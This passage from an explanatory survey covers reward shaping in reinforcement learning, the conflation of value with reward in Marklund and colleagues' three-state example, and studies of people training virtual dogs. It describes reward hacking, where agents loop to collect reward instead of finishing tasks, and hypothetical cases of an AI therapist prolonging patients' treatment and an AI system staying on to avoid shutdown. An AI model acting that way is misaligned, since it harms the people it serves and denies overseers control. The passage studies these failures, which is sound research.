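When attempts have a time limit, the agent's best choice can depend on whether a state keeps its potential when time runs out. Suppose a person overestimates D and gives it a potential of 3, and each attempt stops after ten steps. An agent that starts in D and goes straight to the goal gets 1 − 3, or −2. If D keeps its potential at the end, an agent that waits there until time runs out gets about −1.95, which is slightly better. If the potential drops to zero at the end, waiting gets −3, so going to the goal is better.

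A designer can make the same mistake without using potentials. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the same potential, including end states. In a task of fixed length, such as the forager's 200 steps, this is harmless. In the corridor, where the agent can end the task itself, an extra 0.2 per step makes standing still worth 2 and finishing from D worth only 1.2.

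### Potentials that change during training

A person's view of what is valuable may improve as they watch an agent, and some designers want the potential to improve with it. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes over time. At each step, the designer must subtract the old state's potential when the agent left it and add the new state's discounted potential when the agent arrives. The terms then cancel as before. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses this result to keep refining its potential throughout training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) takes the potential from the agent's own value estimates, which change constantly.

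Bahrpeyma is more cautious about how widely the theorem applies. Many modern agents store their past steps and learn from each one repeatedly. If the software keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but uses a newer one for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both from the latest potential, they do cancel, but the agent is then working on a slightly different problem after each update. If the potential also depends on what the agent has learned so far, the proof applies to a larger system that includes the agent's internal state, and Bahrpeyma argues that one should not assume the guarantee carries over to the original task.

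### Advice that is not a potential

People often find it easier to say which move is good than to put a number on every state. On a grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the obvious advice is to reward every move right or down, but that reward isn't a difference in potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting such advice into a potential automatically. The agent learns the potential during training, so that the shaping rewards come to match the advice. This potential depends on the action as well as the state. They believed that the best policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

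Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. An ordinary potential lowers the estimates for all the actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. With this method, the shift differs between actions and depends on the current potential, not the initial one. They tested the method on a four-square grid with deliberately bad advice, which gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration.

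Behboudian and colleagues then corrected the method by having the agent add the current potential back before comparing actions. The agent now overcame the bad advice, but when they gave it good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential it added back had changed since its earlier shaping rewards were computed, and this mismatch discouraged the moves the adviser recommended.

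Their own alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, doesn't change the reward. The agent learns one set of estimates from the true reward and another from the advice, and chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training. In the terms of the first section, the advice becomes a score for the next action instead of a reward. With good advice, agents learned faster than unadvised ones on a grid of 400 squares and in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With bad advice on the small grid, they still found the best route. These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers let the advice fade over 5 attempts when it was bad and over 50 when it was good, a choice that requires knowing in advance how good the advice is.

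Bahrpeyma reviews other ways to use a reward that is not a potential, most of them developed for bonuses that encourage exploration. One method by Forbes and colleagues lets the agent collect any bonus during an attempt, provided that the full amount is subtracted before the attempt ends. A later method from the same group corrects the bonus at each step so that the agent never prefers an action that looks worse under the true reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for its rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than using no bonus. But it relies on the agent's estimates of the true reward to come.

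### When a potential speeds up learning

The theorem describes the best policies for a given reward, but an agent may take a very long time to find one. Parr notes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora had already recognized this as a practical concern because of the equivalence with starting estimates. When an agent has to reach a goal, estimates that start too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the environment. If the estimates start high and chance plays no part, the time grows much more slowly, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to the next.

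Even with a perfect potential, shaping can fail if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the exact value of every square on a 25-by-25 grid, so that every correct step earned 0 and every wrong step earned slightly less. The agent learned quickly when all the Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With a start of 1, every action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so it has to try all of them, often several times. With a start of −1, even a wrong step can turn out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. By their analysis, the best start is just below 0, because the first correct action the agent finds in a state then immediately looks better than the rest.

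Starting estimates are difficult to choose for a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. In theory this does not change the best policy. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried several constants with each starting value, and only the constant that matched the starting value let the agent learn the best route within 250,000 steps. They also tested a neural-network agent on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to get out, using the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably with two of the constants they tried and did best with the one that cancelled the penalty of 1 per step. On a grid with the same penalty, however, the matching constant made every ending attractive, and some agents learned to head for a square where an earlier attempt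 had run out of time.

Shaping can also penalize a correct step if the potential rises too little, which is likely to happen with human estimates. Suppose a person ranks the squares of the corridor correctly but sees little difference between them, giving A, B, C and D potentials of 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The correct step from B to C earns 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.9, or −0.045. Staying in B earns −0.09 and going back earns −0.135, so the correct step is still the best. But a new agent whose estimates start at 0 receives a loss for the correct step and then prefers actions it has not tried. Müller and Kudenko show that any smoothly varying potential gives some steps a reward of the wrong sign. A potential that grows exponentially towards the goal reduces the problem.

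Some agents never recover from a poor start. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within safety rules while they learn, includes a test in which potential-based shaping made training slightly unstable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. In another test, training broke down and the agent ended up with the safest policy it could find, which earned no reward. These results are compatible with the theorem because the best policy was the same with and without shaping, even though the agent didn't reach it.

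There is much less theory on when shaping helps than on when it is safe. Bahrpeyma describes an early result by Laud and DeJong, who measured the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. If shaping makes that number small, learning time depends on the size of the part of the environment relevant to the task, not on the size of the whole environment. More recent work bounds the *regret*, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves such a bound for an agent whose potentials come from records of past behaviour, even if that behaviour depended on facts missing from the records.

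Gupta and colleagues' theorem, described in the first section, assumes that someone supplies a good enough value estimate. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) builds on it by using past data to calculate lower and upper limits for the value of each state. The guaranteed limit on regret depends partly on the widest gap between these two values, so the benefit grows as the estimates become more accurate. On small simulated tasks, agents using this method lost much less reward than agents using a standard exploration method or Gupta and colleagues' method. The guarantee assumes that the past data covers every state and action, which is hard to achieve in a large environment. As in Gupta and colleagues' method, the agent never receives the value estimates as reward.

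## A three-state example in which rewarding value gives the worst outcome

The hypothesis is about rewarding an agent for being in a valuable state, not for the change in value. Marklund and colleagues refute it with an environment that has only three states. Even if the agent is rewarded with perfectly accurate values, the policy that maximises this reward collects the lowest true reward possible in the environment.

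### The environment

The three states are:

- the *common state*, with a true reward of 0
- the *instrumental goal*, with a true reward of −1
- the *terminal goal*, with a large true reward, M

At each step the agent chooses "move" or "stay". From the common state, moving takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, moving always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or the instrumental goal indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

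A salesperson's work has roughly this structure. On most days there is no customer. When one turns up, the salesperson spends a day negotiating, which costs something, makes a sale the next day, and then waits for another customer. The salesperson doesn't want to negotiate for its own sake, but a day with a customer is much more promising than a day without one.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the agent averages 19/17, or about 1.12, per step. No policy does better. An agent that stays in the common state averages 0, and one that stays at the instrumental goal averages −1, the lowest possible average because no state has a lower reward. Marklund and colleagues call a policy that averages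 −1 severely misaligned.

As in the continuing version of the corridor, we find the values by subtracting the best average, 1.12, from each reward and adding up the results. Only the differences between values matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. An agent at the instrumental goal has skipped a 15-step wait, which counts as a loss of 1.12 per step, so this state's value is about 16.8. At the terminal goal, the agent gets 20 in one step instead of the average 1.12 and then returns to the common state, so the value is about 18.9.

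Now suppose these values become the agent's reward. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 per step. Cycling earns 16.8 + 18.9 every 17 steps, or about 2.1 per step. The agent therefore waits for its chance and moves to the instrumental goal, as a person would, but then stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step. A salesperson doing the same would keep the customer talking and never close the sale.

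The person who supplied the values judged every state correctly, so better judgement would not have helped.

### How little conflation is enough

In practice, a reward is more likely to contain some value than to consist of nothing else. Marklund and colleagues define the *degree of conflation*, β (beta), as the weight that value has in the mixture:

c × proxy reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

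Here β is above 0 and at most 1, c is any positive number and k is any number. Rescaling the rewards by c and shifting them by k leaves the best policies unchanged. If c is 1 and k is 0, the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value.

Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the proxy rewards of the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal earns p₂ per step, and cycling earns (p₁ + εp₂ + εp₃) / (1 + 2ε). With some rearranging, staying is better if

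p₂ > (p₁ + εp₃) / (1 + ε)

and p₂ is also higher than p₁. When ε is 1/15 and p₁ is 0, this means that p₂ only has to be more than a sixteenth of p₃. A mixture of degree β has p₂ = −(1 − β) + 16.8β and p₃ = 20(1 − β) + 18.9β, so the agent stays once β is above about 0.126.

| β | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Average proxy reward for cycling | True average reward of the agent's best policy |
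|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 1.13 | 19.87 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.31 | 19.85 | 1.24 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | −1 |

At the threshold, the proxy still looks reasonable because it rewards the terminal goal 16 times as much as the instrumental goal. As β rises, the true reward stays at its maximum up to the threshold and then drops straight to its minimum, so a designer who tested a proxy with β at 0.12 would see nothing wrong.

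The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the proxy always contains at least that much value, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1.

The order matters here. For any given degree of conflation there is a version of the environment in which it is disastrous, but in any given version a small enough degree is harmless. The threshold for several versions follows from the inequality above:

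| | M = 3 | M = 20 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ε = 1/15 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| ε = 1/1,000 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so a very small amount of value is enough only if M is very large and ε is very small. The proof in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues uses the simpler conditions that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, the proof requires an M above 900, although an M of 20 is enough if ε is 1/30.

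Marklund and colleagues also illustrate the result with a proxy that equals the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. They say the agent will stay there if ε is small and M is large. But M cancels out of the inequality, and staying earns more than cycling only if ε is below 1/19. Their drawing uses an M of 20 and an ε of 1/15, which is slightly too high. With those numbers, staying would earn 1 per step and cycling would earn 21/17, or about 1.24, so the agent would do the task properly.

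### The same result as a picture

The drawing shows a triangle in which each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. The terminal goal is at the top, the common state at the bottom left and the instrumental goal at the bottom right. Every way of dividing time among the states is a point in the triangle, but the agent can reach only a thin sliver along the bottom edge, because it can spend at most 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal. The sliver is also a triangle, and its bottom corners are the policies of staying in the common state and staying at the instrumental goal. Its top corner, far to the left, is the policy of cycling.

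A reward corresponds to an arrow, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver that lies furthest in the arrow's direction. The arrow for the true reward points almost straight up because 20 is much larger than 0 or −1, so the top corner, cycling, is best. But the top corner is only slightly higher than the bottom edge, so a small tilt to the right makes the bottom right corner the furthest point. Adding value to the reward tilts the arrow to the right because the instrumental goal has almost as much value as the terminal goal. A smaller ε makes the sliver thinner, so a smaller tilt is enough.

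### Rewarding the change instead

Suppose the designer keeps the true reward and adds the change in value at each step. The agent maximises its average reward, so there is no discount factor.

| Step | True reward | Change in value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to leave the common state and failing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common state to instrumental goal | 0 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Instrumental goal to terminal goal | −1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
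| Terminal goal to common state | 20 | −18.9 | 1.1 |
| Staying at the instrumental goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The changes in value cancel over a full cycle, so a cycle still earns 19 and cycling still averages 1.12 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal still averages −1, because the value doesn't change while the agent stays there. The best policy is therefore the same as before. But the designer has to keep the true reward, because the changes alone average 0 under every policy and would give the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

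An agent can also use the values to score its next action. At the instrumental goal, moving leads to a state worth 18.9 and staying leads to one worth 16.8, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring action moves on. The same three values produce the best policy when used in either of these ways and the worst when the agent collects them as reward.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) write in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* that earlier theory on shaping covered only discounted rewards. They proved that an agent maximising average reward can also recover the policy that was best before shaping, whatever the potential. Their potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, so the agent adds the potential back before comparing actions.

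One example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for finding rubbish. Rubbish tends to appear near people, so it helps to advise the robot to keep the person in view. But a robot that always followed this advice would let rubbish pile up elsewhere. In tests with imperfect advice of this kind, agents that had to obey the advice never learned the best policy, while agents that received it as shaping did, and faster than agents without advice.

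### Which environments are at risk

Marklund and colleagues think that two properties of their example make an agent sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues give an informal version in slides for a 2025 talk: true reward is sparse and instrumental states are easy to return to.

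The boat race has both properties. A boat can finish a race only once, while the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing. For the forager, being at the water without food has no true reward, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. However, an environment without these properties isn't necessarily safe. The self-driving cars had nothing to revisit, yet they earned more by crashing halfway than by staying parked.

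The agent's choice also depends on how long it has to wait for a new customer. If one always arrived immediately, ε would be 1 and a cycle would take three steps. With M at 20, an agent rewarded only with value would then earn about 6.3 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and 6.7 by cycling, so it would cycle. Using a person's values as rewards is therefore safer when the agent can quickly restart the task.

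### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases to suggest how the problem could arise outside a toy environment. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check their locks. Human therapists often treat the disorder by exposing patients to whatever triggers the urge and asking them to resist it, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer.

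Suppose the AI therapist's reward is learned from people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Rewards learned from choices can contain value, and under some conditions consist entirely of it, so the AI would probably receive some reward for each minute of resistance. Once a patient recovers and no longer needs the AI, that reward stops. The AI could therefore get more reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely instead of moving on to longer ones.

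Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would fix this once it noticed, but they expect the AI might then pursue another instrumental goal that needed its own fix. The incentive also depends on the AI having only one patient. If it had a waiting list, it could start earning from the next patient as soon as the last one recovered, as in the high-ε version of the example.

In the second case, a person wants an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are then instrumentally useful, and a reward that conflates means and ends rewards the system for each one. The system might therefore stay on to keep taking these steps. This again requires that the steps can be repeated and that reward stops at shutdown. A designer could remove this incentive by rewarding each step only once. The usual argument is different: an AI might resist being switched off because it can't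 achieve its other goals once it is off.

Neither case comes from an experiment. Marklund and colleagues cite evidence from agents trained on video games, mainly one that stops at the top of a ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 covers only this environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for future work. Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent maximises average reward, but many agents discount future reward. Discounting makes the example somewhat less fragile. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the threshold for β rises from 0.126 to about 0.14 if both the agent and the values use a γ of 0.99, and to about 0.25 if they use 0.9. The threshold rises because an agent that discounts more gives less weight to staying at the instrumental goal forever and more to the 20 it can get on the next step.

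Marklund and colleagues warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. This strictness doesn't show in the three-state example, because the definition has three adjustable numbers, c, k and β, and only three rewards to match. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, one can leave the other two rewards correct, give the instrumental goal any reward from just above −1 to about 17.8, and still find a β that fits. With a thousand states, the same three numbers would have to fit a thousand rewards, which a person's uneven hints would almost never allow. The theorem wouldn't apply to a reward that doesn't fit, but that reward could still cause the same failure, because the agent's choice depends on how much the reward favours states the agent can stay in.

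There is also the question of how bad the worst outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue against using the lowest possible value as a yardstick. It describes what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas the main concern about misaligned AI is harm as a by-product of some other goal. They suggest comparing an agent with two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the return from a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number from 0 to 1, if

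performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Another example uses Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Replacing a carefully built city with random blocks would give a value close to the orthogonal value. A city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be much worse for a designer who is afraid of spiders, but an agent is unlikely to build one by accident.

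By this standard, the label overstates the three-state result. If the environment would stay in the common state without an agent, the baseline value is 0 per step, so an agent that earns −1 per step is harmful because it does worse than no agent. But the example contains nothing like a city that people have built and the agent could destroy, so it does not show that conflation leads to catastrophe.

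### Broader results on imperfect rewards

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also finds that small errors in a reward can have severe effects, though for different reasons. It considers an agent powerful enough to bring about whichever state of the world it values most. The agent's values match the human's except in a certain share of states. If there are finitely many states and the human considers none of them perfect, an error in a single state can be enough to cause the worst outcome. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings correctly, but gives the highest value to the setting that makes two trains crash.

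The three-state example fails in a different way. With β at 0.13, the proxy still gives the terminal goal by far the highest reward, so an agent that could pick the state with the highest reward and stay there would choose correctly. The agent fails because it can't stay there. The errors also differ in how likely designers are to make them. Cross and colleagues prove that a disastrous error is possible, but not that a designer is likely to make it. Designers regularly make the conflation error, as most of the experts in the forager study did when they rewarded states according to how good they seemed.

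In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument that doesn't involve conflation. They consider a highly capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes and is fixed in advance. They prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences the reward must contain for the agent to avoid catastrophe. The limit is roughly the amount of information needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the reward has to cover, given that the agent will be unable to bring about most of them. For an agent that maintains an electricity company's software, they estimate that the reward could have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes to specify.

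The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is strong because people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous, but they leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

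They also conclude that the danger comes from competence, and that an agent choosing at random would be harmless. The same is true in the three-state example. Suppose M is 20, ε is 1/15, and the agent tosses a coin to choose "move" or "stay". In every 33 steps, it spends on average 30 in the common state, two at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and earns 18, or about 0.55 per step. This is half of what the best policy earns, but far better than the −1 earned by an agent that perfectly maximises a proxy with too much value in it.

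One remedy they discuss is to limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by ending its training early or keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier model. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with the right limit does better than an uninformed policy, even if the proxy contains very little information. But the limit also restricts how much good the agent can do.

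The other remedy is to keep learning what people want while the agent acts. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had first asked whether he meant food too. In the three-state environment, a person who saw the agent staying at the instrumental goal could lower the reward there, and the agent would leave once that reward fell below a sixteenth of the reward at the terminal goal.

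## People training a virtual dog

Psychologists have tested whether people training a virtual dog lower their rewards when the dog exploits those rewards. Most people did not, apparently because they used rewards to show the dog which moves were right and did not expect it to collect them.

### The garden-path task

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path into a house without stepping into the garden. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The path starts at the bottom left, goes up to the top left and then turns right to the house at the top right. The other four tiles are garden. The path is the four-square corridor from the first section with a bend in it, so its tiles keep the letters A, B, C and D, with the house after D. Unlike in the corridor, a dog at D can also step down into the garden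 and cut back to an earlier part of the path.

After each move, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers converted each setting to a number from −1 to 1.

The study compared two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A *reward-maximising* learner tries to collect as much praise as it can over time. An *action-feedback* learner treats praise as a sign that its action was correct, and picks the action with the best feedback in each state.

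A reward-maximiser and an action-feedback learner can behave differently if the feedback contains a positive cycle and the reward-maximiser gives enough weight to future rewards. Teachers therefore have to avoid positive cycles only if they expect a reward-maximiser.

### Judging single moves

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each judged 24 moves by 24 different dogs, which covered every possible move on the grid. Ho and colleagues added up each person's feedback for six moves that form a loop from A to B, C and D, down through two garden tiles, and back to A. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. The total averaged 1.20, more than the largest reward for a single move, and a dog could earn it again on every lap.

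About nine in ten participants said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

The researchers also grouped people by their pattern of feedback. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house. The remaining five had little in common, and only one of them gave the kind of feedback that a reward-maximising dog would need.

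Rewarding every path tile is worse for such a dog. Suppose praise is worth 0.5, a scolding −0.5 and entering the house 1. If the teacher rewards correct moves, including leaving the garden, a dog at D can step into the garden for −0.5 and return through B and C for three praises, earning 1 every four steps, or 0.25 per step. If the teacher rewards every path tile, the dog can walk back and forth between C and D and earn 0.5 per step without being scolded. Walking back and forth also requires less patience. It is worth more than entering the house whenever γ is above 0.5, while looping through the garden is worth more only if γ is above about 0.83.

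Of the 17 people who rewarded every path tile, 12 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest these people may have been teaching an easier lesson first, such as staying on the path. This group came closest to fitting the hypothesis, because they rewarded the dog for being in a good place.

### What a positive loop rules out

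The loop also shows that people were not rewarding the change in value because, leaving discounting aside, the total would then have been 0.

Advantages don't fit either, because they add up to less than 0 around the loop. The advantage of a move is its true reward plus the change in value, and the only true reward in the loop is a penalty for being in the garden. The total is negative whether the teacher compares each move with the best behaviour or with the dog's usual behaviour, as long as the standard stays the same.

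One explanation is that people report whether a move makes things better or worse, but not by how much. For the loop to total 0, the penalties for the two steps into and through the garden would have to equal the combined rewards for the other four moves. A person who praises and scolds with roughly equal force will give the loop a positive total.

### One dog over many days

The second experiment tested whether teachers would remove the loop once they got to know a dog. Each of 37 people trained one dog for eight game days and expected a bonus that depended on how well it learned. But the researchers had scripted the dog to improve for five days, perform perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walk the loop on the eighth.

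This time 24 of the 37 gave the loop a positive total, and the average fell to 0.67. People kept rewarding correct steps as the dog improved, though with smaller rewards. They also judged the dog's ability accurately from day to day, so a failure to notice its progress doesn't explain why they kept rewarding it.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), repeated this with 41 people and a dog that performed perfectly for seven straight days. The loop's average total then fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from 0. This weakens the earlier result, because people did roughly balance this loop given enough time. But they still gave about 0.4 for a correct step on the path, and the researchers did not test the shorter loops. A learner that maximises reward would also have had more than a week to discover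 the loop while it still gave a net reward.

The 2019 paper also tested whether physical and verbal feedback mean different things to people. One group of 40 could use only a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit. Another 40 could use only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 people created at least one positive cycle, compared with 35 in the second.

### Dogs that really learn

The dogs in these experiments did not respond to feedback. But for the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues also ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the dog or child on the screen was a program that learned from the feedback. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and the other two inferred from the feedback which policy the teacher probably wanted. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten steps each.

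People taught all six programs to stay on the path. The programs that inferred the teacher's wishes also learned to enter the house, but the reward-maximisers often kept walking around to collect more praise. Of the three parts of the hypothesis, the reward-maximisers partly succeeded on manner, since they kept to the path as a person would, and failed on completion.

The participants could see this happening but didn't cut the rewards. They gave the reward-maximisers about as much for each correct step as the other programs. In one experiment, they gave slightly more to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. These programs were also harder to teach than the ones that learned purely by trial and error, so greater competence made the outcome worse, as in the three-state example.

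A reward-maximiser could learn the task. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished walking backwards or into the garden, taught it to all six programs within the same ten days. People could reward and punish the same actions, but they seldom did so in this way. The result was similar when the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

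All of these experiments used the same nine-tile layout, and participants knew the dog or child was virtual. Ho and colleagues think real dogs and children may also understand feedback as communication, but they did not test this.

### Praise as information

Teaching this way makes sense if the learner can interpret the feedback. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that feedback works best as information about how valuable an action is. They describe a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then leaves the room. If the toddler only wanted encouragement, she would have no reason to go on, but if she took it to mean that she was close to opening the box, she would keep trying.

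Giving information also takes less work than rewarding progress. A trainer who rewards a pigeon for each step towards a button has to punish every detour that could become part of a cycle that earns net positive reward, and the number of possible detours grows with the size of the task.

But even a learner that treats praise as information can mistake a means for an end, because it still has to work out why the teacher values the action. In another of their examples, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She might conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, or she might come to value sharing for itself. The praise can support either conclusion, just as Alice's choice of vegetables did not reveal whether she liked them.

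### Rewards for what comes next

People also use rewards to suggest what the learner should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learning agent, and participants could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also click on an object to attach the reward to it, although the program ignored which object they chose.

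Although the instructions described these rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the researchers concluded that people meant the reward as a hint to pick it up.

A Q-learning agent can't use the reward as a hint, because it credits the reward to whatever it has just done, such as turning to face the shelf. If the person repeats the hint while Sophie hesitates, Sophie earns reward for hesitating, which is a small-scale example of conflation.

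On average, about 70% of the participants' rewards were positive. Most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. In a task that ends on success, this much praise can give an agent a reason to delay finishing, as the extra 0.2 per step does in the corridor.

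Still, only one of the 18 failed to teach Sophie the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions. So human rewards can sometimes train a reward-maximising agent. Sophie's low γ of 0.75 may have helped, because it makes long loops less attractive. Thomaz and colleagues found that people rewarded Sophie more often as training went on, because they could see that it was working, whereas the dog trainers reduced their rewards as the dog improved.

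### The same step, praised or punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback for a move depends on how the learner usually behaves. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green area, some saw an alright dog that took an unnecessarily long way around it, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long way around.

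People gave the first step of the third round an average reward of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good, on a scale from −50 to 50. The step was identical in all three cases, so a reward that depends only on the state and the action can't produce this pattern.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an advantage measured against the dog's current behaviour. This advantage is positive for any improvement, whereas the advantage in the first section was never above 0 because it compared each action with the best one. Suppose a trainer values the route through the green at 0, the long way at 6 and the shortest permitted route at 10. Taking the long way then has an advantage of 6 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good dog.

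This fits the bad dog and the good dog, but not the alright dog, which should have got feedback of about 0. People punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog. They may have compared its path with the best route and lost patience when it failed to improve. The decline in rewards over many days fits the proposal better, but only partly. Once a dog behaves perfectly, a correct step has an advantage of 0, yet people were still rewarding correct steps after seven perfect days.

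### Learning from advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, around their proposal. Many agents calculate how much better an action turned out than expected and use the result to adjust their policy. In COACH, the person's feedback replaces that calculation. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The agent doesn't plan its actions to collect feedback, so it has no reason to go in circles to get it.

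The researchers compared COACH with Q-learning on a simulated grid. When the simulated trainer rewarded every correct move, COACH did well, but Q-learning got stuck in loops that earned positive reward. When the feedback equalled each action's advantage over the agent's current policy, COACH did best, and Q-learning still failed in 14% of runs after 100 attempts. But when the only feedback was the true reward, Q-learning did well and COACH did badly, unless the researchers let each reward also affect earlier actions.

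An agent that treats feedback as a fixed amount can respond to praise by abandoning the correct behavior, as happened in a test on a real robot. The robot used TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was less than the robot had predicted for staying still, so it lowered that prediction.

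COACH also has limits. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can settle on worse behaviour than it should, whether the feedback consists of rewards, advantages or information about which policy is right. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges with all three types of feedback.

### What people's feedback resembles

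Bahrpeyma concludes from the work of MacGlashan and colleagues that this kind of feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. The dog experiments support only part of this conclusion. The table compares the feedback people gave with the feedback they would have given if they had followed a single rule.

| If feedback were | Total for the garden loop | Correct step by a fully trained dog | Same step by dogs with different pasts |
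|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the new state | Positive | Positive | Same |
| The change in value | Zero | Positive | Same |
| Advantage over the best action | Negative | Zero | Same |
| Advantage over the dog's current behaviour | Negative | Zero | Different |
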